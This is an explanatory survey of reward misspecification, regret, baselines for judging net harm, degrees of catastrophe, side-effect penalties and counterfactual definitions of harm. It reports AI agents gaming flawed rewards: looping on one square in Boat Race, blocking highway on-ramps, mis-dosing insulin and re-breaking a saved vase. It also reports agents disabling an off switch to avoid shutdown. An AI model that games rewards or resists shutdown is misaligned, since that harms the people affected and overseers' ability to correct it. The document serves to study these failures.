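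The difference between observed and hidden reward can mislead by itself. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one square to collect its reward instead of going round the track. Its hidden reward was higher than its observed reward, but still far below the roughly 45 points available. In Safe Interruptibility, which tests whether an agent will avoid being switched off, Qwen3 got a high hidden reward by accident, because it mistook the switch for something to collect and walked straight into it.

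The prompts left out what the games were about, which explains some of the low scores. When the researchers told another Qwen3 model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half the maximum.

The researchers found a clearer gap when they trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward. These models at first scored badly on both measures. In Boat Race, the 7 and 14 billion parameter versions reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden reward ended near zero. Designers who recorded only the observed reward would have concluded that training had worked.

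In another game, Distributional Shift, the layout changes but the observed and hidden rewards are the same. GPT-5-mini scored −34.1 out of a possible 40 or so, partly because it misjudged its position relative to a gap in the lava. This was a lack of ability, and further training largely corrected the same weakness in the Qwen2.5 models.

#### Accurate reward models, poor policies

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score answers, and then train the policy on its scores. A reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy. Suppose it scores 99% of its test answers correctly, and the best of these has a true reward of 0.9. The other 1% are of an unusual kind with a true reward of 0, but the model scores them at 1. Its average error is only 0.01, yet a policy trained to maximise its scores will give that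 kind of answer every time. The policy gets a true reward of 0 when it could have got 0.9, so its regret is 0.9.

Part of the problem is that benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025). *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on one such benchmark, RewardBench2, was negatively correlated with how well language models did after training with the reward model. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted their performance considerably better.

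The grid games with hidden rewards and the reward models both involve a faulty reward signal, so they are not evidence of goal misgeneralisation. Either problem can cause a policy to have a large regret, and the size of the regret does not identify the cause.

### Predicting new behaviour from old

Even a perfect record of training may do little to narrow down the size of the gap between expected and realised reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much such a record reveals about an agent's choices outside training. They assume that the agent acts on a world model, an internal model of what its actions will cause, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in training. They also assume that the agent always chooses what it expects to work best.

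In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. Its designers then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Two world models fit the training data equally well but give different success rates for these patients.

| World model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
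| Second | 80% | 40% |

If the first model describes the real world but the system has learned the second, it will choose treatment 0, and 20% of patients will do well instead of 80%. The regret is 0.6, even though the system has the right goal and made no errors about the effects of treatment in training.

The data allow such a wide range because only 40% of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 across all patients. Nobody observed the other 60% at that blood pressure, so their outcomes could shift the advantage by up to 0.6 in either direction. The system may therefore believe that the advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Since this range includes zero, observers cannot rule out either treatment.

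With the same success rates, observers could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure. Observing the system in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, they cannot rule out any decision, however much training data there is.

The example so far assumes that the system's goal matches its designers' goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned its own measure of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when the intended measure indicates a good outcome. By the learned measure, the advantage of treatment 1 could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If observers know nothing about how the system's goal relates to the intended one, the range is −1 to 1, the same as before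 they observed the system.

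## At what point does low performance become net harm?

Low performance becomes net harm when deploying the system leads to worse outcomes than not deploying it. A score alone cannot show this, because designers can set the zero point of a reward scale almost anywhere.

### Why a negative score proves nothing

Suppose two policies each act for 10 steps, and one earns a total of 4 points while the other earns −3. If the designers add 1 point to the reward for every step, the totals become 14 and 7. The weaker policy now has a positive score, but its behaviour is the same and it is still 7 points behind. In general, adding a constant c to the reward at each of T steps adds cT to the return of every policy, or c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) with discount factor γ, so the differences between their returns stay the same.

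*Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, a student exercise, describes a task of fixed length that pays +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for running into the edge of the world and 0 otherwise. Students must say whether the signs of these rewards matter or only the intervals between them, and the correct answer is only the intervals.

Designers can even shift the rewards for different moves by different amounts. They give each state a number Φ, called its potential, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is 3 at the start, 5 at a halfway point and 0 at the end. The move to the halfway point then earns 2 points more and the move to the end earns 5 points less, so the total changes by −3. Every other route from the same start to the end also changes by −3, because the potentials in between cancel out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation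 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if all starting states have the same potential, this changes every return by the same amount. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number.

The argument fails when a policy can affect how long the task lasts. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, point out that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to finish as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough constant makes it best to carry on. Suppose one policy earns 10 points in 5 steps and another earns 12 points in 10 steps. If the designers subtract 1 point per step, the totals become 5 and 2, so the first policy now scores higher.

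Zero is meaningful in such a task because it is the reward the system earns at every step after the task ends. De Asis and colleagues restore the original order by shifting this later reward as well. With γ at 0.9 and a deduction of 1 point per step, they would also deduct 10 points on ending, the discounted total of the deductions if the task continued forever. But a scoring rule sets the reward after a game ends, and that reward need not match what people would have had without the system.

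Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show in *Correlated Proxies* that the sign means little in practice. They trained policies on flawed rewards, then scored them by the true reward. For comparison, they also scored an ordinary "base policy" for each task and, in four of the five tasks, a policy trained on the true reward. The table gives median true rewards.

| Task | Trained on true reward | Base policy | Trained on flawed reward |
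|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −0.93 | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −2.65 | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −43.4 | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Watering tomatoes | 8.54 | 5.86 | 2.35 |
| Language-model answers | not tested | 16.37 | 9.16 |

In traffic control, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time, so even an excellent policy has a negative score. In the last two tasks, the policies trained on a flawed reward have positive scores, although they do much worse than the base policy.

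### Possible reference points

A threshold for harm therefore needs something to compare the score with. Suppose an AI system runs a power grid and achieves a value of 70 in its first year. All the values in the table are invented.

| Reference point | Value |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 100 |
| Chosen reference policy: last year's version of the software | 80 |
| No deployment: human operators run the grid | 60 |
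| Human left in charge: the system passes every decision to the operators | 58 |
| Inactive system: nobody adjusts the grid | 20 |
| Random actions | 5 |
| Worst possible policy | −200 |

The system's regret relative to the best possible policy is 30. Some researchers divide regret by the difference between the best and worst cases, which here gives 30 / 300 = 0.1. If the human operators could have achieved 75 instead of 60, both figures would be the same, but the system would have done harm instead of good.

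The worst case represents what a capable and malicious system would do, which Marklund and colleagues argue is not the main worry about AI. They compare the main worry to people cutting down a rainforest, who harm the animals while pursuing something else, but much less than if they set out to torture them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) does define catastrophe by the worst case. It proves that any error in specifying human values, however small, allows for some proxy that leads to catastrophe. The proof constructs a proxy that disagrees with human values only in a tiny region around the worst outcome. The paper describes this proxy as not particularly natural, so the theorem shows that such a proxy is possible but not that a system is likely to learn it.

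Research on games often uses random actions as the zero point for performance, but they make a poor threshold for harm because their effects depend so much on the environment. In the building game Minecraft, a player who pressed buttons at random would hardly affect anything, so the result would be only slightly worse than having no such player. On a power grid, random switching could cause blackouts, so a system could do better than chance and still leave a city worse off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which random behaviour is safe and catastrophe requires competence, but not every environment meets them.

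Having an inactive system can be very different from having no system at all. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. A self-driving car that scraped a wall would do better than a car with nobody steering, but worse than one with an ordinary driver.

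Whether scoring below a reference policy indicates net harm depends on which policy is chosen. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking has occurred when a policy trained on a plausible proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, since the designer might have done better to use the base policy. In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, and the base policy makes these cars drive much as people do. The policy trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. Because the base policy is a fair stand-in for a world without the system, the trained policy's lower true reward is good evidence of net harm within the simulation.

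In the language-model task, the base policy was the model before reinforcement learning. Scoring below it shows that reinforcement learning made the answers worse, but people might still have been better off with those answers than with none. Similarly, the power grid system does worse than last year's software but better than the human operators.

A policy can closely resemble a good reference policy and still produce very different results. In the insulin simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin at any moment. The differences accumulated, and typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue on theoretical grounds that keeping a system close to a trusted policy can fail as a safeguard, and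 they report some supporting evidence from a language model. Designers therefore have to compare outcomes as well as actions to tell whether a system did harm.

In 2021, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a "hippocratic principle" that an AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone. In her setting, the AI can hand any decision to the user, and Marklund and colleagues explain that the reference point is an agent that always does so. This is usually close to not deploying the AI, though it differs a little on the power grid because operators lose time waiting for the system to pass decisions on. Kosoy also judges "worse" by the user's own beliefs, so the standard would be misleading if the user badly misjudged the alternatives.

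Only a comparison with the no-deployment baseline directly shows whether people would have been better off without the system. However, nobody observes that baseline, and a single threshold does not distinguish minor harm from severe harm.

### Degrees of catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues address the second weakness by adding another reference point. They call the no-deployment baseline the baseline value, V∅. It covers everything that happens from the moment the agent becomes available, weighted by the designer's preferences and discounted over time.

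The other reference point is the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The real world is related to those preferences because people have spent a long time improving it, they will keep improving it, and evolution has fitted their preferences to it. For instance, people did not choose the amount of oxygen in the air, but they evolved to need it. The orthogonal value excludes all three advantages.

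Many courses of events are unrelated to what people want, so the definition has to pick one. Marklund and colleagues use the simplest probability distribution over possible courses of events, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. They then define performance V as η-catastrophic, for any η from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

Performance that meets this condition for one value of η also meets it for every smaller value, so the largest such η is the natural measure of degree. For performance between the two reference points, it is

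η = (V∅ − V) / (V∅ − V⊥)

The degree is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the orthogonal value, and can be read as the share of existing and expected benefits that the agent undoes. With a baseline of 60 and an orthogonal value of 0, a robot that lowers the total to 59.9 by breaking a vase has a degree of about 0.002. The formula makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. The scale also stops at 1, so a world that has lost everything people value gets the same score as one that a malicious system has made even worse.

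#### A grid with a calculable baseline

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a grid of 48 × 48 squares whose opposite edges join up. One square is the best place to be and another is the worst. The reward for being on square s is

e^(−d₊² / 2σ²) − e^(−d₋² / 2σ²)

where d₊ is the distance to the best square, d₋ is the distance to the worst, and σ is 5. The reward is therefore close to 1 near the best square, close to −1 near the worst, and close to 0 far from both.

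The designer has not yet worked out where the two special squares are, and each is equally likely to be anywhere. Any course of events unrelated to their positions is therefore as likely to pass near one as the other, so its average reward, the orthogonal value, is 0.

The baseline is higher because people have already been at work, so the starting position is probably near the best square. If the designer deploys no agent, the position has a 0.8 probability of moving one square closer to the best square at each time step, and otherwise stays where it is. With γ at 0.9, staying at the starting position forever would be worth about 4.1 on average. People's further progress would add about 3.7, for a baseline of about 7.8. An agent that achieves 3.9, half the baseline, is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

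With these figures, an agent that froze everything at the starting position would achieve about 4.1, so its degree would be 3.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.47, even though it destroyed nothing that existed when it arrived. Almost half of the baseline value is progress that people had yet to make, and preventing it counts as much as undoing what they had already achieved.

#### A city in Minecraft

Marklund and colleagues use a Minecraft example to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value is a real catastrophe, since nobody would regard any path across a grid as one. They imagine a designer who has spent a long time building a city and wants an AI to help finish it. The designer has a phobia of spiders, so the worst possible city would be one where every building looked like a giant spider.

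The game world in their example has 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. Twelve symbols of Python are enough to specify a distribution in which every arrangement of blocks is equally likely. An arrangement drawn from it would almost certainly be a jumble with no buildings or parks, so the city would be lost. The city would also be lost under another very simple distribution, which fills the whole world with air.

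Marklund and colleagues argue that no distribution describable in 12 symbols or fewer is likely to produce a good city or spider-shaped buildings, because a program would need more symbols than that to specify either. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst case, which is where they think the results of a misaligned but not malicious AI belong. They acknowledge that this argument is informal.

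The answer also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the designer's ideal city, and the simplest distribution might then give the best possible outcome. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological and expect all common ones to give much the same answer. They prove that simple distributions cannot give much probability to complex outcomes. Roughly, if a language has 100 different symbols and an outcome takes k more symbols to describe than the distribution does, the distribution gives that outcome a probability of at most about 100⁻ᵏ. But the exact bound includes a constant that depends on the language, and if the constant is large, the bound could be useless for a particular city.

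#### The designer's uncertainty

The definition also depends on a prior, a probability distribution representing the designer's beliefs before building the agent. The designer may be uncertain about how the world works and about how to write down their own preferences. Marklund and colleagues average performance over both kinds of uncertainty. They use the designer's beliefs instead of the agent's because an agent's beliefs are part of what the designer needs to evaluate.

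The degree describes a way of building agents, before anyone knows how a particular agent will turn out. Two designers with different priors could give the same project different degrees. To judge a system already in use, we have to put its realised value and the best available estimates of the two reference points into the formula. This extends the original definition but keeps its scale.

### Shortfall and harm on one scale

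Suppose the power grid has a baseline of 60 and an orthogonal value of 0. The table shows three possible first years, with invented forecasts and results.

| Forecast | Realised | Shortfall | Compared with the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 20 | 10 above | Net benefit |
| 90 | 45 | 45 | 15 below | Net harm of degree 15 / 60 = 0.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 below | Net harm of degree 10 / 60 ≈ 0.17 |

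A realised value of 70 would disappoint the designers, but the city would still be better off than with its human operators. The system with a forecast of 50 performed as expected and did harm. A power company might release such a system because it had never measured what its operators achieved, or because it wanted to save on their wages. A system with a forecast of 40 and a realised value of 50 would beat its forecast and still do harm.

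Shortfall and net harm are therefore independent measures, since either can occur without the other. But the benefit the designers expected is the forecast minus the baseline, and the system does net harm when the shortfall is larger than that benefit. With a forecast of 90 and a baseline of 60, the expected benefit is 30, so a shortfall of 20 still leaves a benefit of 10, while a shortfall of 45 causes a net harm of 15.

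The degree of harm does not depend on where the designers put zero. If they subtract 100 from every value, the baseline becomes −40, the orthogonal value becomes −100 and the realised value of 45 becomes −55. The degree is still 15 / 60 = 0.25, because it uses only differences between values.

### What the baseline depends on

#### Whose preferences count

Marklund and colleagues measure everything by the designer's preferences, which may conflict with those of the people affected. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation, the true reward represents the patient's health and the flawed one prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. The policy trained on the flawed reward scored −599,000 on health, against −72,600 for the base policy. An insurer that cared only about cost might have considered the trained policy a success.

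It can be less obvious which reward to judge harm by. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward includes the political cost of certain decisions and the flawed reward leaves it out. Someone who thought that only health should count might prefer the "flawed" reward. To say whether a system did net harm, evaluators first have to say whose values they are using and how they weigh one person's gain against another's loss, since a good average can hide people who were badly hurt.

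#### What would have happened anyway

Comparing conditions before and after deployment can easily mislead. Suppose the value of the power grid falls from 60 to 50 in a year of severe heatwaves. If the human operators would have managed only 40 in the same heat, the system did good. The opposite mistake can occur when conditions would have improved without the system, as in the grid of 48 × 48 squares. An agent that kept everything there as it was would appear harmless compared with the first day.

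The baseline for the year in question is always an estimate, even with a good comparison group. If it is 60, give or take 10, an actual value of 45 clearly indicates net harm, but 55 could mean either harm or benefit, so a report should leave it unclassified.

#### Which alternative the system displaced

"Without the system" can mean that no AI system is deployed, or it can mean whatever would actually have happened otherwise. Suppose the power company's system achieved 70, the human operators would have achieved 60, and the company would otherwise have bought a rival AI system that would have achieved 75. Marklund and colleagues use a baseline in which no agent is deployed, so they would count the system as a benefit of 10. Compared with what would actually have happened, it is a small net harm of 5.

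Although the product is useful, it harmed the city's residents by keeping out a better one that would have left them better off. We should compare the product with human operators to judge whether the city gains from using AI at all, and with the rival to judge the purchase. Anyone who reports net harm should state which alternative they have in mind.

The alternative also changes after deployment. Suppose the operators retire once the AI takes over. Some years later the system achieves 50, and switching it off would reduce that to 30 because nobody remembers how to run the grid. Deploying the system did harm, since the operators would still have achieved 60, but switching it off now would add to the loss. If designers then compare a new version with switching the system off, their baseline is 30 rather than 60, and a version that achieves 45 looks like a large benefit.

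#### How far ahead to look

A short evaluation can miss damage that comes later. In Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping game, the agent's reward first peaked just before the agent cleared most of its forests. Someone who judged the agent at that peak would have seen it as skilled.

Discounting can have the same effect as stopping early. Suppose a system does 2 points better than the baseline in each of its first 10 steps, then causes irreversible damage and does 5 points worse in every step after that.

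| Discount factor γ | Discounted gain | Discounted loss | Total compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.0 | 17.4 | −4.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 2.7 | +6.2 |

For the same events, the system does net harm if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and net good if γ is 0.8. The formula for η uses the designer's choice of γ, so a designer who gives little weight to the future can correctly calculate a low η for a system that does severe harm later.

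### Baselines in penalties for side effects

Research on side effects also compares what an agent does with a baseline, but it uses the comparison to train the agent. The aim is to stop an agent from, say, breaking a vase that its reward does not mention. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a total reward of

task reward − β × deviation from the baseline state

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shouldn't prevent all change. Their example is an agent that has to make an omelette, which must be able to break eggs.

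Relative reachability measures deviation as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. If there are 100 possible states and breaking a vase puts 20 of them permanently out of reach, the deviation is 0.2. Unlike a test of whether the agent can return to the baseline state, this measure penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one.

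Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use attainable utility instead. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and measure how much each action changes the agent's ability to earn them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the most the agent could earn on extra reward i after taking that action. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Counting gains would make no sense in a measure of harm, but in training it is meant to discourage actions such as disabling the off switch, which makes an agent better able to earn almost any reward. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, some agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch. However, penalising gains can also hinder useful changes.

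The choice of baseline matters here too, and each choice creates its own bad incentive:

- **The starting state.** In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. An agent that pays for any departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because otherwise the sushi will be gone. With this baseline, agents trained on either relative reachability or attainable utility did so.
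- **A world in which the agent never acts.** In another game, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break.
- **Doing nothing for one step.** With this "stepwise" baseline, the agent compares each action only with inaction at that moment. It no longer has any reason to put the vase back, but in the car on the winding road it pays nothing for spilling coffee, since inaction would have caused a crash and spilled the coffee anyway.

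The vase example shows most clearly how these penalties differ from a test for net harm. An intact vase is better than the no-deployment baseline, so a test for net harm would count it as a benefit, but the penalty treats it like any other deviation.

The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, comparing this with one step of inaction gives a penalty of only 1, because an idle agent could still disable the switch at the second step. Comparing it with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. The remedy is to simulate the agent continuing to do nothing and compare the results further ahead.

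Both groups judged their agents by a separate performance score hidden from the agents, rather than by the penalty. In one of Turner and colleagues' games, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 2 on the hidden score if it pushes a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. An agent that reaches the goal and traps the crate therefore scores −1, while one that stands still scores 0.

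## Can a system that helps on average still harm people?

A system can make people better off on average while leaving some of them worse off than they would have been without it. A test for net harm against the no-deployment baseline offsets those people's losses with other people's gains, whereas a measure of counterfactual harm counts only the losses.

In moral philosophy, the most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) expresses this definition mathematically, so that a machine can take expected harm into account when choosing an action.

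### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In the paper's main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover.

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but half of the patients who are allergic to treatment 2 would have recovered untreated. For every 100 patients, treatment 2 therefore kills 10 who would otherwise have lived.

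| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benefit: recovers, but would have died untreated | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Harm: dies, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

To calculate harm for one patient, let a be the action the system took, y the outcome and U(y) the patient's utility, a number for how good that outcome is for her. Let y* be an outcome she might have had under a stated default action, which here is no treatment. Then

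harm = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)), summed over all y*

The probability P(y* | a, y) is how likely the default was to lead to y*, given what actually happened to this patient. The second part is how much better off she would have been under y*, or zero if she would not have been. Benefit has the same formula with U(y) and U(y*) swapped inside the brackets. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a patient who dies after treatment 2 has suffered an expected harm of 0.5, because she had an even chance of recovering untreated. Before treatment, her chance of dying after treatment 2 is 20%, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

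Richens and colleagues prove that, for any action,

change in expected utility = expected benefit − expected harm

where the change is relative to the default. Both treatments raise expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so a system that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer the first. It will always accept one more unit of harm in return for one more unit of benefit. Doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, systematically favour treatment 1.

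To represent such a preference, they subtract a penalty:

harm-penalised utility = U − λ × harm

The number λ is the system's harm aversion. At λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8 but treatment 2 scores 0.7. The system chooses a treatment with one more unit of harm only if it also brings at least 1 + λ more units of benefit.

Penalising risk does not have the same effect as penalising harm. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and hand back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, although the trade can't leave her worse off. With a small penalty it multiplies the investment, and with a larger one it cancels. Cancelling lowers her average return by $20, which the formula breaks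 down into a benefit of about $31 and a harm of about $51. An assistant that penalises harm never cancels. It multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 12 and makes the trade if λ is higher.

### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

Designers might hope to avoid counterfactuals altogether, for example by asking doctors to give lower ratings to deaths after treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that no such scheme works everywhere. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as nearly all rewards in machine learning do. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Three theorems follow:

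- A system that maximises harm-penalised utility, with λ above zero, never chooses a strictly harmful action in any environment.
- For a system that maximises the user's own expected utility, there is a distribution shift after which its objective permits strictly harmful actions.
- The same is true of every other factual objective, if the system has at least two actions besides the default.

The second and third theorems assume that outcomes matter enough to the user that, for any two actions, the best outcome of either is better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would violate this assumption, but few people have such preferences.

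An invented example shows why the third theorem holds. Drugs P and Q each have a recovery rate of 80%, compared with 50% for no treatment. Q has an expected harm of 0.1. The expected harm from P is 0 if the 20% who die after taking it would all have died anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have recovered untreated. The recovery rates are the same in both cases, so a factual objective gives P the same score in both. An objective that favours P is strictly harmful in the second case, and one that favours Q is strictly harmful in the first. If the objective scores the drugs equally, the system may pick the wrong one in either case.

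None of this requires goal misgeneralisation. In the second theorem, the system pursues exactly what the user wants, and the result holds even if the system retrains fully after the shift. Its regret is zero, and so is the shortfall if the designers forecast the recovery rate correctly. The system has the right goal and is able to pursue it, but it still kills patients whom an equally effective treatment would have spared.

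The theorems show that a damaging shift exists for each objective, but not how often such shifts occur. The proposed remedy also has a difficulty, because the two cases for drug P produce identical data. A harm-averse system could distinguish them only if it already had an accurate model of how the drug works, which the first theorem assumes it has.

### A slightly lower dose

Richens and colleagues used a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, to see how much harm aversion would matter in practice. The model comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials and predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. They measured harm against a dose of zero, so a patient counts as harmed if her symptoms improve less with the drug than they would have without it.

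The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose has 90% less expected harm and only 2% less effect. A dose between these has half the expected harm of the 19.3 mg dose and 0.2% less effect. Near the most effective dose, small gains in average effect therefore come with large increases in expected harm.

However, the harm is small. Under the paper's formula and parameters, it is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. A harm aversion of 100 lowers the best dose only to 17.3 mg. The calculation also leaves out side effects, because it counts only the change in symptoms.

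In the same model, a factual objective can fail after a shift. Responses initially vary more at higher doses, so penalising variance also leads to lower, less harmful doses. Richens and colleagues then suppose that untreated patients begin to vary widely and that the drug reduces this variation. The variance penalty now selects a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average effect.

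### When something else would have done the same damage

The counterfactual account has trouble with backup causes. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses this example to argue for a different definition of harm. It also gives a military example, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

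Under their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. Her outcome is worse than a default utility, which is a level of well-being that serves as the standard in that situation.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Under their test for a cause, we can change the action while holding some facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

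Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting only some of an action's effects. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have. If we ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so Alice harmed him.

But the modeller has to decide which effects to ignore. Suppose that in one case Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2, and in another she shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues nevertheless ignore the effect on Eve in the theft case and include it in the shooting case, because they think most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the theft. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result.

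Beckers and colleagues admit that their own definition also leaves room for choice. In their example, an autonomous car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting the driver, Bob, and injures him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because a collision would have injured him more. Bob insists that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but they consider it useful to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree.

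Richens and colleagues respond with cases in which too much counts as harm under the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. Under the rival definition, we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

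The definition can also miss some harms. If Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague pays him back, Bob ends up with the amount he started with. That amount is the obvious default, so Bob is no worse off than the default. The first condition therefore fails, and the theft counts as harmless under the definition.

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm by comparing the actual outcome with the best that any alternative would have given, up to the default utility. With survival as the default, this changes the verdict on the two treatments, because someone who dies after either one might have lived with the other. Averaged over all patients in the example, each treatment has a harm of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so this measure does not distinguish between them either.

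The rival definition has an advantage in a dispute about a single accident because it handles backup causes with one general rule. It is harder to use across thousands of decisions because it requires checking every alternative action and many combinations of fixed facts. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable in general but expect most practical models to be small. The aripiprazole model is already a problem because its doses and outcomes are continuous.

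### Failing to help

If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, yet few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues and Richens and colleagues both avoid counting this as harm by choosing a suitable default. Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility, which Robin still has without the new clubs. The default in Richens and colleagues' definition is an action, in this case keeping the clubs.

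The default can change with the circumstances. Beckers and colleagues point out that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in parts of Europe where nobody expects one.

The choice of default can change the amount of harm, as the treatment example shows. Suppose a patient dies untreated, and treatment 1 would have saved her with probability 0.6. If a doctor had a duty to give her that treatment, the default is treatment 1, and the doctor's inaction caused an expected harm of 0.6. For a passer-by who did nothing, the default is no treatment, so the harm is zero.

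Beckers and colleagues object that a default action always has zero harm, because it is compared with itself. Their example is a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do. Compared with no treatment, the drug did harm the patient. This answers the objection, but a figure for counterfactual harm is then meaningless without a stated default.

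### What no trial can reveal

A patient either receives a treatment or does not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. A randomised trial shows that 50% recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment, but not whether those who died after treatment would have lived without it. The share of patients harmed could be anywhere from zero to the 20% who die after treatment. These limits are the same for treatments 1 and 2. Their harms of 0 and 0.1 come from assumptions about how each treatment works, and no trial comparing recovery rates could confirm them.

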